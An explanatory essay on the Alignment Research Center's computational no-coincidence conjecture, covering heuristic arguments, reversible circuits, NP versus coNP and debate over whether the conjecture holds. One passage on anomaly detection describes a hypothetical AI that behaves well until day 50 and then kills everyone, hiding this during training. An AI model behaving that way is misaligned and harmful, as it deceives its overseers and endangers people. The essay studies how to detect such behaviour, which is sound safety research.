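# The Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center's Theory Agenda

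## What is the no-coincidence principle, and why did ARC need it?

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an unproved statement in theoretical computer science about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that turn one string of bits into another. Roughly, if a circuit has a property far too unlikely to hold by chance, then something in the circuit's structure explains it, and a short piece of text can identify that structure. Eric Neyman published the conjecture in February 2025, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

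Neyman's post made public an assumption that ARC already relied on. ARC had formulated the conjecture in 2023 and, by the time he wrote it up, had not worked on it directly "for a while", but belief in the conjecture was "at least partly load-bearing" for the group's belief in its whole agenda.

### Gowers and the digits of π

The assumption started in pure mathematics with the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, whose paper *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023) asked why mathematicians hold firm opinions about claims that nobody has proved. One of his examples is π. Most mathematicians think π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in random digits, so a 7 appears one time in ten and the string 137 one time in a thousand. Nobody knows how to prove this, or even how to rule out that the digits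 are only 0s and 1s from some point on.

Gowers's own argument for normality has two steps. First, if the digits had a bias, there would have to be a reason for it. This step applies the no-coincidence principle, which says that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Second, nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias visible within the first million digits, but computers had checked 62.8 trillion without finding one.

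ARC illustrates the no-coincidence principle by supposing that the digit 3 made up 11% of π instead of 10%. In a million digits, that would mean 10,000 more 3s than the 100,000 expected if the digits were random, an excess of about 33 standard deviations. The principle implies that there would then be an explanation that would show a mathematician why 3 is so common, though it might fall short of a proof. This differs from reasoning by induction. Someone who saw the excess in the first million digits and reasoned by induction would predict that it would continue, and might be right forever even if there were no reason for the pattern. In that case the principle would be false, even though induction had worked.

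Mathematics does contain apparent coincidences on this scale. For example, e raised to the power π√163 equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. This happens because the number can be expanded as a series whose first two terms, 640,320 cubed and 744, are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are tiny.

The principle applies only to "outrageous" coincidences, which for Gowers roughly means events that are very unlikely given one's prior expectations and also very simple to describe. For example, π has six 9s in a row starting at the 762nd digit after the decimal point, which he finds surprising but not surprising enough to demand an explanation. His only justification for the principle is the long experience of mathematicians, and he says he finds it rather mysterious that it holds up so well.

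ARC's favourite real example is Chebyshev's bias. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and you would expect an even split. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that the primes with remainder 3 are slightly ahead. The reason, which mathematicians seem to have missed for decades, is that the even split holds for the primes and their powers counted together. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so more of the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 to balance the total.

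This explanation takes only a minute to follow and came long before any proof of the bias, but it is not itself a proof. When Neyman wrote, mathematicians could prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Part of that assumption may since have been proved. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes by remainder. The bias may still be unproved, because the "strong forms" may well require more than that.

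### Arguing without proof

The point about squares is a heuristic argument. It makes a claim plausible without proving it, and a new consideration could overturn it. Three ARC researchers, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), had already tried to formalize this kind of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They identify one step that such arguments rely on heavily. If you know how likely A and B each are, but nothing about how they are related, you presume that they are independent and multiply the two probabilities.

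Take twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, and ask how many lie between 10,000 and 10,100. Around there roughly one number in ten is prime. Treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, and each x has about a 1 in 100 chance of starting a pair. With a hundred values of x, you should expect about one pair. (There are in fact four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091, which is on the high side but no scandal.)

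The same calculation also predicts about one pair of primes that differ by 1, which is wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The calculation presumes that the two numbers' chances of being prime are independent, and noticing this connection overturns that presumption. Parity also raises the twin-prime estimate, because if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too and therefore more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the long-run estimate by about 30%.

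New information can change the conclusion of a heuristic argument, but not that of a proof. A program that checks proofs gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, and that answer is final. Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that always returns a best guess and revises it whenever someone supplies another argument. They listed the properties such a program should have, but knew of no program that had them all.

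Heuristic arguments also differ from experiments. If you run a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time, you have excellent evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, better than a heuristic argument could give, but you don't know what in the circuit causes this. Checking all 2ⁿ possible inputs, where n is the number of input bits, wouldn't tell you either. Each case would come out right for no visible reason, so you would have replaced one large coincidence with many small ones. This is why ARC cares about the length of an explanation.

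The 2022 paper contains an early form of the no-coincidence idea, under the slogan "everything happens for a reason". It predicts that whenever mathematicians find a regularity like Chebyshev's bias, they will eventually find a heuristic argument for it. To show how widely such arguments apply, its authors sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing one for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, and I think most readers would agree, since they were judging how convincing their own arguments were.

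The equation a³ + b³ = c³ is a more persuasive example. A simple independence estimate predicts infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, including about three with a and b up to a million, but there are none. Finding none in that range would be only a 5% fluke, but there is a reason for it. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The paper's best candidate for an exception to the pattern is the consistency of strong axiom systems, such as the usual axioms of set theory, where it leaves open whether a heuristic explanation exists.

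### Why a safety group cares

A trained neural network is also a mathematical object with a surprising property. Its loss on the training data, which measures how badly its predictions miss, is far lower than that of a network with random weights. ARC wants a complete explanation of how the structural features of a network such as GPT-4 produce this low loss, in a form that an algorithm can use.

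One use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a system produces its behaviour by a different route from the one it used in training. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, ARC's Mark Xu gave the example of an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and kills everyone from day 50 on. Its developers train it only up to day 40, so they see nothing wrong. But any accurate explanation of its good behaviour must include the step "the date check always comes out the same way". That step fails on day 50, so the anomaly can be detected even if nobody has worked out what the AI is about to do.

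False alarms are a problem. A harmless network trained entirely before 2024 will also meet a date it has never seen. Filan pointed out that an AI may have good reasons to reason in new ways when it faces a new situation, and Xu called the difficulty of distinguishing harmless cases from sinister ones "the heart of the issue". He hopes that a good definition of mechanism would distinguish them, so that a network that has learned to add would count as using the same mechanism when it adds larger numbers than it has seen before. ARC did not yet have such a definition.

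ARC's other use is estimating rare failures. If a network does something disastrous once in a billion runs, ordinary testing will almost certainly miss it. In an extreme example from Christiano and colleagues, distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. For many circuits, an argument based on the circuit's structure can distinguish them with exponentially less computation.

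This resembles mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute, and the methods may overlap. Anthropic's interpretability team has used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label, and ARC was also interested in learning models of that activity. But ARC does not need anyone to understand the result, because it does not think it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will make sense to humans. It also wants to account for all of the network's performance, so it cannot rely on convenient assumptions, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Such an explanation would presumably have to include many brute facts about the training text, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

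ARC argues that such explanations exist based on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. ARC counts a network's low loss as such structure and concludes that it has an explanation too.

This goes beyond Gowers's use of the principle, which he applies only to sufficiently natural statements. On his account, a statement becomes less natural the more arbitrary constants it contains, and "This network has low loss" is a statement about billions of particular weights. ARC therefore needs a version that covers messy, arbitrary objects, and the explained surprises in number theory support that version only indirectly. Even if an explanation exists, the principle doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it.

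Neyman reported that some researchers ARC had spoken to shared the intuition and others did not, and that it was hard to argue about such an informal claim. A formal conjecture at least gives doubters something to refute. ARC wrote that it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and "pivot to a new research direction" if the conjecture proved false for reasons deeper than a mistake in its wording.

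### Circuits, verifiers and advice

ARC chose circuits as the setting because they are simple, yet many mathematical statements translate into claims about them. A circuit passes a string of bits through gates, each of which performs one small operation. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

The 2022 paper works through a circuit with three input bits. If you presume that its gates are independent, you estimate that it outputs 1 on about 47% of inputs. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the AND gates share an input. Being told about the shared input lets you correct the estimate. Computer scientists call this kind of extra information advice.

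The conjecture uses reversible circuits, whose gates never lose information. A NOT gate, which flips a bit, is reversible because you can recover the input from the output. An AND gate is not reversible, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible circuit shuffles the possible strings, so each output comes from exactly one input.

A verifier is an algorithm that reads a circuit and an advice string, then accepts or rejects. It must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. The advice's length and the time needed to check it matter, but finding it may take any amount of work.

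A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and in coNP if every "no" does. Gowers explains the difference by asking whether a number n has a factor smaller than k. If it does, you can show me the factor. If it doesn't, you can show me the complete list of n's prime factors, and I can quickly check that they are prime, that they multiply to n and that none is smaller than k. So this question belongs to both classes, which is unusual.

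To show that a circuit sometimes outputs 1, it is enough to give an input on which it does. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that would show, for every circuit that never outputs 1, that it never does. Most experts doubt that one exists, because they believe NP and coNP are different. The coincidence in ARC's conjecture is also a claim that no input of a certain kind exists, so requiring a short proof of it in every case would assume the experts are wrong. ARC instead asks for advice that makes the verifier accept but need not prove the coincidence, provided that for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the verifier accept.

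## What exactly does the conjecture say, and why in this form?

The conjecture is about reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. Such a circuit C has property P, the coincidence ARC considers, if no input ending in n zeros goes to an output that also ends in n zeros. When n = 1, for example, C has P if all four three-bit inputs ending in 0 go to outputs ending in 1. A circuit that only flips the last bit has P, but one that leaves every bit unchanged does not, because it sends 000 to 000.

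The conjecture is that there is a single polynomial-time verifier V, which takes a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- If C has P, then some π makes V accept, and the length of that π is at most polynomial in the size of C.
- For at least 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

V could meet the first condition alone by accepting everything, or the second alone by rejecting everything, so the difficulty is in meeting both. The first condition must hold for every circuit with P, while the second may fail for up to 1% of random circuits. ARC suspects that the advice need not be much longer than the circuit's description.

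The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defines a random circuit as one with n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three and applies a gate to each group, chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. ARC thinks the exact definition probably matters little as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix the bits well.

Some ways of generating random circuits would make the conjecture trivial, though. The best-known reversible gate, the Toffoli gate, flips its third bit only when the other two are both 1. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore maps all zeros to all zeros and can never have P, so a verifier that rejected every circuit would satisfy the conjecture.

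### How unlikely is P?

To estimate the chance of P, ARC treats a random circuit as a completely random shuffle of all the strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free. Each of them has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of landing on an output that ends in n zeros, so you should expect 2ⁿ hits. P requires that there be none. If you treat the inputs as independent, which is very nearly right, the chance of that is

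(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

ARC doesn't give a worked example, but one is easy to calculate from its recipe. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them are expected to produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10^455,000.

That is the chance for one circuit, but there are many circuits. At n = 20, the recipe produces circuits of 8,000 gates. There are 40,320 choices for each gate and 60! ways to order the wires in each of the 400 layers, which gives at most about 10^70,000 circuits. If each had a 1 in 10^455,000 chance of having P, you would not expect even one to have it by accident.

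This comparison matters because ARC doesn't want the no-coincidence principle to apply to every unlikely event. It takes 10 bits to specify one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of coming true, about ten of them will, and we shouldn't look for a reason for each one. ARC calls a coincidence outrageous only if it is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect it to occur for any of the objects we could have picked.

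By that standard, P is not outrageous when n is small. At n = 10, the chance of no hit is about 1 in 10^445, but the choices of gates alone give about 10^4,600 circuits, so enormous numbers of them should have P by chance. From around n = 16 or 17 on, chance alone should no longer produce such circuits, because the number of circuits grows far too slowly to offset the shrinking probability, e^(−2ⁿ).

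The small cases don't refute the conjecture, because at n = 10 a verifier can try all million or so relevant inputs. Circuits much bigger than the recipe's don't refute it either, for a similar reason. A circuit would need very roughly 2ⁿ gates before accidents became likely, and a verifier could then try all 2²ⁿ inputs in polynomial time, because the time allowed grows with the size of the circuit.

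The random-shuffle model can't be literally true because almost all shuffles (strictly, almost all even ones) need exponentially large circuits, as He and O'Donnell (2024) note in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits*. ARC instead relies on a conjecture that fast algorithms can't distinguish a random reversible circuit from a random shuffle. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, proved a weaker kind of randomness that concerns only a limited number of inputs at a time.

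The model also gives the wrong probability for P itself. The circuit that flips every bit has P, because it turns n final zeros into n final ones. At n = 20, ARC's recipe produces that circuit with a probability of at least 1 in 10^70,000, while the model's estimate for P is 1 in 10^455,000. This one circuit therefore makes the estimate too low by hundreds of thousands of orders of magnitude.

ARC sees this error as the reason to believe the conjecture. The model leaves out structure, and the bit-flipping circuit has P because of an easily identified structure, 3n NOT gates side by side. If chance alone essentially never produces P, then any circuit that has P should have some structure of this kind. ARC's later post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* applies the same model to the chance that a random reversible circuit leaves every input unchanged, and concedes that heuristic arguments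 of this sort are "extremely flawed". ARC claims that when one fails, a better argument will show why.

### The versions that ARC rejected

ARC started with random graphs made of three groups of n points, where each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability about 1/√n. With n = 10,000, such a graph typically has about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. ARC counted it as an outrageous coincidence if a graph exceeded about n^1.75 triangles, or ten million here, by a margin that grows slowly with n. That many triangles is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect any of the possible graphs to have them by chance.

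The no-coincidence principle holds in this setting. A polynomial-time verifier could just count the triangles, so ARC looked for one that runs in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of edges, and found one. One such verifier uses linear algebra. An excess of triangles on this scale forces an imbalance in how the groups connect, which random graphs almost never have. A list of numbers no longer than the graph is enough to demonstrate the imbalance.

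Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which resemble determinants but are much harder to compute. ARC concluded that the principle held in these settings only because they were too simple to allow anything more complicated. It moved on to circuits, which can express even Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes.

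In ARC's first attempt with circuits, C took n bits and output a single bit, and the coincidence was that it output 1 for every input. This fails because ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions. Their gates lose information, and deep circuits lose so much that, under some of the most natural ways of generating them, most output the same bit whatever the input. A circuit that always outputs 1 isn't surprising when a large share of random circuits do the same.

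Even with a cleverer recipe, the verifier's task would be too easy. It could run C on 50 inputs and accept if it got 1 every time. A circuit that always outputs 1 would pass, and one that behaved like a random function would pass with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. The verifier would not need the advice, so the conjecture would be true without any explanation of the circuit's behavior.

ARC next considered circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because a circuit that behaved like a random function would output all zeros on only one input in 2ⁿ, and a polynomial-time verifier would almost certainly miss such inputs. But random circuits of this type still tend to give a constant output.

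Reversible circuits can't collapse, because every output comes from exactly one input. For the same reason, some input to a reversible circuit always produces all zeros, so ARC had to adapt the property. The adapted version fixes the last n input bits at zero, leaving 2n free bits, and considers only the last n output bits. A circuit has property P if those output bits are never all zeros. This places the previous version, with its 2n input bits and n output bits, inside a reversible circuit, which needs 3n bits to hold the 2n free inputs and the n fixed ones.

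Neural networks were the natural alternative to reversible circuits, given what ARC wants to explain. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that Paul Christiano, then at ARC, chose reversible circuits because random neural networks caused difficulties. Depending on the function that each neuron applies, they too can collapse to a constant. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) have since worked out which networks avoid this and stated a version of the conjecture for them.

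ARC isn't attached to the reversible version either. If someone found a sampling trick that made it trivial, ARC would revise the statement.

### Why 99% and not 100%?

A single hit shows that a circuit lacks P, but it is hard to vouch that a circuit has no hits. In the neural-network version, Aaronson suggests thinking of a hit as an input that triggers the "kill all humans" outcome.

This is as hard as any problem in coNP. The Alignment Research Center shows this with a reduction, a way of translating one problem into another. The reduction starts from the question of whether an ordinary circuit D with n input bits ever outputs 1, and turns D into a reversible circuit C′ whose 3n bits form three blocks of n, called x, y and z. C′ changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. Running C′ twice restores the original string, so C′ is reversible.

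If D outputs 1 on some x, C′ leaves the input with that x and an all-zero z unchanged. The output then still ends in n zeros, so C′ lacks P. If D never outputs 1, C′ changes every all-zero z to all ones, so C′ has P. C′ therefore has P exactly when D is unsatisfiable, meaning that no input makes D output 1.

The post's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" here instead of "unsatisfiable". The error matters to the argument because unsatisfiability is the standard hard problem in coNP. With the correction, the reduction supports the post's conclusion.

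Suppose V made no mistakes, so that some advice would make it accept a circuit if and only if the circuit had P. That advice would be a short proof of P that is quick to check. Every problem in coNP translates into a question about P, so every problem in coNP would be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, a verifier that makes no mistakes exists. Changing 99% to 100% in the conjecture would therefore make it equivalent to NP = coNP, which is why ARC describes the conjecture as a much weaker version of that statement.

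Taken literally, that change would make the statement false, because a few random circuits have P and V must accept those. A follow-up post from March 2025, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, makes the statement precise by applying the second condition only to random circuits for which P is false. ARC accepts either wording, since the two are equivalent if only a vanishing fraction of random circuits have P. If the fraction didn't vanish, P would not be much of a coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

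If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP. That would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. (Here P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, not ARC's property.)

ARC agrees with most experts that NP and coNP differ, so it needs a reason to think that 99% is achievable when 100% isn't. Its reason is that nearly all random objects look random. For example, a long random string of bits will almost certainly have between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros and no very long run of alternating 0s and 1s. A few random strings break these rules, but a verifier that is allowed some errors can flag them all as suspicious without checking further.

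V could likewise begin by counting a circuit's gates of each type and accept immediately if the proportions were unusual, because a circuit with some structure might have P. It would sometimes accept a circuit without P, but only one that random sampling rarely produces. A verifier that was allowed no errors would have to determine whether each unusual circuit actually had P, and nobody knows how advice could help it do that.

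One of ARC's examples shows that some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose C leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. Whether an input is a hit then depends only on those 2n bits. The last n of them are zeros, so there are 2ⁿ cases instead of 2²ⁿ, and each case has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being a hit. On average, there is one hit, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%.

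Roughly 37% of such circuits have P, and as far as anyone can tell, nothing in their structure distinguishes them from the 63% that don't. V has to accept every circuit with P, but the advice can only show that the first n bits pass through unchanged. V must therefore accept circuits on that basis, which means it will also accept most of those without P. These mistakes matter little because a random circuit almost never leaves n of its bits unchanged.

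The example also shows that an explanation, in ARC's sense, doesn't have to prove P or even make it more likely than not. Pointing out the untouched bits raises the chance of P from e^(−2ⁿ) to 37%, so P would no longer be a coincidence that needs explaining.

It is less clear how far the 99% could be raised. Neyman picked the figure to avoid such details and suspects that V could succeed on all but an exponentially small fraction of circuits. The follow-up post argues that the 99% can be replaced with any fixed percentage below 100%, given an extra assumption about how translations between problems treat random circuits. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that he didn't see why that assumption should hold, though he found the stronger conjecture plausible.

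Let ε be the fraction of circuits without P that V wrongly accepts. In the follow-up post's construction, the bound on V's running time may grow exponentially in 1/ε. One suggestion in the discussion of *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* was that, under stronger assumptions, the time might grow only as fast as log(1/ε). Neyman objected that this would imply NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so ε could be made smaller than one circuit's share of the total while V still ran in polynomial time, and V would then make no mistakes.

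### What the statement leaves out

The conjecture sets no limit on how long it may take to find the advice. This is a large omission for a group that hopes to explain real networks, and proving the conjecture would not supply such a limit.

The advice doesn't have to be an explanation either. ARC hopes for a formal language in which π describes structure, much as a formal proof sets out the steps of an argument, and for a V that checks whether the description makes P plausible. Such a V would be a step towards the program for judging heuristic arguments that Christiano and colleagues wanted in 2022. But the conjecture would also be true if V relied on a trick unrelated to structure, and ARC admits that its formal claim is weaker than the idea behind it. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason like this than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

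ARC doesn't expect a proof of the conjecture. It thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning that nobody could prove or refute it from those axioms. A proof would have to rule out that some of the infinitely many circuits have P by chance, and ARC expects that to be impossible, however unlikely such a coincidence is. This fits with ARC's view that NP and coNP differ, because a proof that they were equal would also prove the conjecture. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works, even if nobody could prove that it does.

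## Is the conjecture likely to be true?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation. A refutation would be hard to miss, because it would also prove P ≠ NP, and Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 24 November 2026) that settling P versus NP was still "far out of reach for man or machine". A proof might attract less notice, but in June 2026 Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure behind a surprising behaviour.

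Fortnow was writing the day after Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The theorem is about circuits that add and multiply, and it doesn't carry over to ARC's circuits. Fortnow notes that a fast randomized algorithm can tell whether an algebraic circuit of the relevant kind computes anything other than zero, but deciding whether a circuit of AND and OR gates ever outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in NP, even when the circuit has only two layers. ARC's question about property P is of the harder kind.

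AI has disproved a different ARC conjecture. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a strengthened form of the matching sampling principle, ARC's later working claim that estimates based on a system's structure can do at least as well as random sampling. The counterexample does not disprove the principle itself, and it has no direct bearing on reversible circuits.

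### ARC's evidence

ARC's main argument is still the chance estimate. Under the random-shuffle model, the expected number of ARC's circuits that have P by luck, across all sizes from n = 17 up, is less than 10^-15,000. That is far too small to support the objection of one reader of Neyman's post, who voted against the conjecture because some coincidence will eventually happen given enough chances. The main dispute is whether the structure behind P always has a description short enough to write down and quick enough to check.

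ARC has a little experimental evidence on this. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center post, another reader asked why a circuit drawn at random from all those with P should have a short explanation. Neyman replied that ARC had tried drawing small reversible circuits this way, and that the structure responsible for P was obvious on inspection. He added that this doesn't settle what happens with large circuits, where ARC relies mostly on the no-coincidence intuition.

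I would not put much weight on these experiments, and Neyman doesn't seem to either. P isn't surprising when n = 3, because about one well-mixed circuit in several thousand should satisfy it by chance, without any structure to explain it. If ARC found obvious structure every time, its circuits probably had few gates.

Random sampling also finds typical circuits with P, but the conjecture has to hold for all of them. A simple structure that constrains only a few gates leaves the others free, so many circuits have it, and those circuits will dominate any sample. A circuit that has P for some convoluted reason could exist at every size and never appear in an experiment like ARC's.

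### Do surprising facts always have reasons?

One commenter called the general no-coincidence principle "almost certainly false". He noted that some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time and then break, and that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. He argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together.

His example of a pattern that breaks was Skewes's number. A standard formula overestimates how many primes there are below x for every x that anyone has checked, but it's a theorem that the true count eventually exceeds the estimate. Skewes's number is an upper limit on where this first happens. But the example suits ARC quite well, because the pattern has a reason. The formula effectively counts each square of a prime as half a prime, so it tends to come out too high. The same fact explains Chebyshev's bias, and it predicts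 a tendency that fluctuations can occasionally overcome.

For long proofs, he cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which shows that some statements have short proofs in a strong axiom system but only extremely long ones in a weaker system. ARC's Jacob Hilton replied that a reason doesn't have to be a proof. The commenter objected that any system of heuristic arguments also has limited power, so it will have its own Gödel statements, which will look like coincidences.

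Let D be a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when its input encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, D never outputs 1, and ARC's reduction turns it into a reversible circuit that has P. A proof of P for this circuit might be extremely long, but V can accept the circuit without one because the circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged, which random circuits almost never do.

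So Gödel statements don't automatically produce counterexamples. This answer is somewhat unsatisfying, though, because V would accept the circuit whether or not set theory was consistent, and the advice does nothing to explain why it is. A counterexample would have to satisfy P and also resemble a random circuit so closely that no short advice could distinguish it from one.

The commenter's other argument came from Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that for many simple systems there is no quicker way to learn what they will do than to run them. If an arbitrary cellular automaton (a row or grid of cells that all update by a fixed rule) takes 15,000 bits to describe and hasn't stopped after 15,000 steps, perhaps it never will, for no reason. The commenter accepted that a bias in the digits of π would need a reason, but thought that mathematicians recognize such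 cases by taste, and that most true statements are arbitrary.

Hilton hoped to replace taste with ARC's test for an outrageous coincidence, which compares an event's improbability with the number of objects it could have happened to. There are about 2^15,000 automata to choose from, so one that keeps running doesn't count as an outrageous coincidence, whereas P does. I find this convincing as an answer to irreducibility, because most "arbitrary" truths aren't improbable. But it doesn't show that the reasons behind the improbable ones are short.

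### Could anyone prove it false?

Another commenter argued that nobody could prove a counterexample. The conjecture allows any polynomial bound on the length of the advice, so a single circuit can't refute it. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits that all have P but need advice whose length grows faster than any polynomial. Proving that the family was a counterexample would require a proof that every circuit in it has P. But that proof has a fixed length, so with small changes it could serve as the advice for each circuit, and the family would not be a counterexample.

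This works for families that are easy to generate, but it has a gap for the rest. V receives only a circuit, so the advice must also show that the circuit belongs to the family. If generating the circuits takes exponential time, there may be no short way to show that.

Neyman pointed out a bigger limitation. The argument covers only constructive proofs, but someone might prove that every V misses some circuit with P without being able to identify the circuit. Different verifiers could fail on different circuits, and adding a new kind of advice to fix one failure would produce a new verifier with failures of its own.

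A disproof of this kind is possible in principle, but it would also have to prove that NP ≠ coNP, so the lack of one is very weak evidence for the conjecture. The lack of a proof is only weak evidence against it, since ARC itself expects the conjecture to be unprovable.

### Inscrutable circuits

Neyman says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. His impression is informed by his PhD in Columbia's theory group and discussions of the conjecture with a few professors, not by a survey. Glauber De Bona, who wrote *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, also leans towards thinking it is false.

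In December 2025, Aaronson gave his own reason to doubt the neural-network version of the conjecture. His hunch is that when a network avoids every bad output, the "default" might be that it does so for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He likes the question because we would learn something about the prospects for interpretability either way.

Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. This seems too strong, because a verifier fails if it misses occasional circuits with P, and those circuits could be exceedingly rare. The conjecture could be false because of a few circuits that no training process would produce.

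Cryptographers may be able to make inscrutable circuits on purpose. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its input-output behaviour. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe that a strong form of it is possible. Suppose you take a circuit that has P for an obvious reason and obfuscate it, using a method that outputs another reversible circuit. The new circuit computes the same function, so it still has P, but a fast algorithm given only the new circuit cannot recover the reason.

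This apparent counterexample fails because the conjecture only requires that advice exist. The advice can consist of the original circuit, a short proof that it has P, and the random bits that the obfuscator used. V reruns the obfuscator, checks that the result matches the circuit it was given, and then checks the proof. This takes polynomial time, and V never accepts a circuit without P. Anyone who kept a record of the obfuscation could write the advice down immediately, but others might never find it.

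An explanation that exists but can't be found is of little use to ARC, so the group hopes to record structure while a network is being trained. Winer suggests that the advice for a network might even be a recipe for producing it. For example, a random seed and a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm determine everything about AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. Checking the recipe by rerunning the whole training process would be slow, so Winer imagines adding a series of longer programs that run faster.

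The recipe argument defends the conjecture only for circuits that someone made by disguising a readable one. Aaronson's worry also applies to circuits that have P but were not made this way. ARC can rule these out only by appealing again to the no-coincidence principle, which Aaronson doubts.

### What the follow-up work established

Nobody has proved ARC's estimate of the probability that P holds. Dunbar and Aaronson say that P is rare, citing a result by Gay and colleagues about limited numbers of inputs.

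A modest version of this claim holds as long as pairs of inputs are close enough to independent. With n = 20, the number of hits would average about a million, with a standard deviation of about a thousand. A circuit with P has no hits, so it is about a thousand standard deviations below the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of this is at most about one in a million, or about 2⁻ⁿ in general.

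That easily satisfies the requirement that fewer than 1% of random circuits have P, but it is far from enough for the no-coincidence argument, which still depends on the unproved random-shuffle model.

De Bona's result shows how V could be made more accurate. A short proof that V accepts a circuit C by mistake consists of a hit, which shows that C lacks P, and the advice that makes V accept C. Deciding whether V accepts C by mistake is therefore a problem in NP, and a reduction can convert C into another circuit, f(C), that lacks P exactly when V accepts C by mistake.

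The new verifier accepts C only if it gets advice that makes V accept both C and f(C). If C has P, it isn't a mistake, so f(C) also has P and V accepts both with the right advice. If C is a mistake, f(C) lacks P, so V may reject f(C) even though it can accept C.

De Bona has to assume that V succeeds on this second try at least some fixed fraction of the time, which he calls Reduction-Regularity. If the fraction were one half, each round would halve the errors, and 14 rounds would cut the error rate from 1% to below one in a million. But if f squared the circuit's size each round, the bound on the running time would go from the cube of the original circuit's size to its 49,152nd power, which is still technically polynomial.

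He admits that f might preserve whatever structure caused V's error, so that V would err every time. He hopes that translating through an unrelated problem would remove that structure, but reductions tend to add their own. ARC's, for example, produces circuits that leave n bits unchanged, and V has to be lenient with those. The assumption needs a translation whose output looks fairly random to V, and it isn't clear that one exists. Even if it does, the result would only show that the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. De Bona thinks this should lower confidence in the conjecture, though he can't say by how much.

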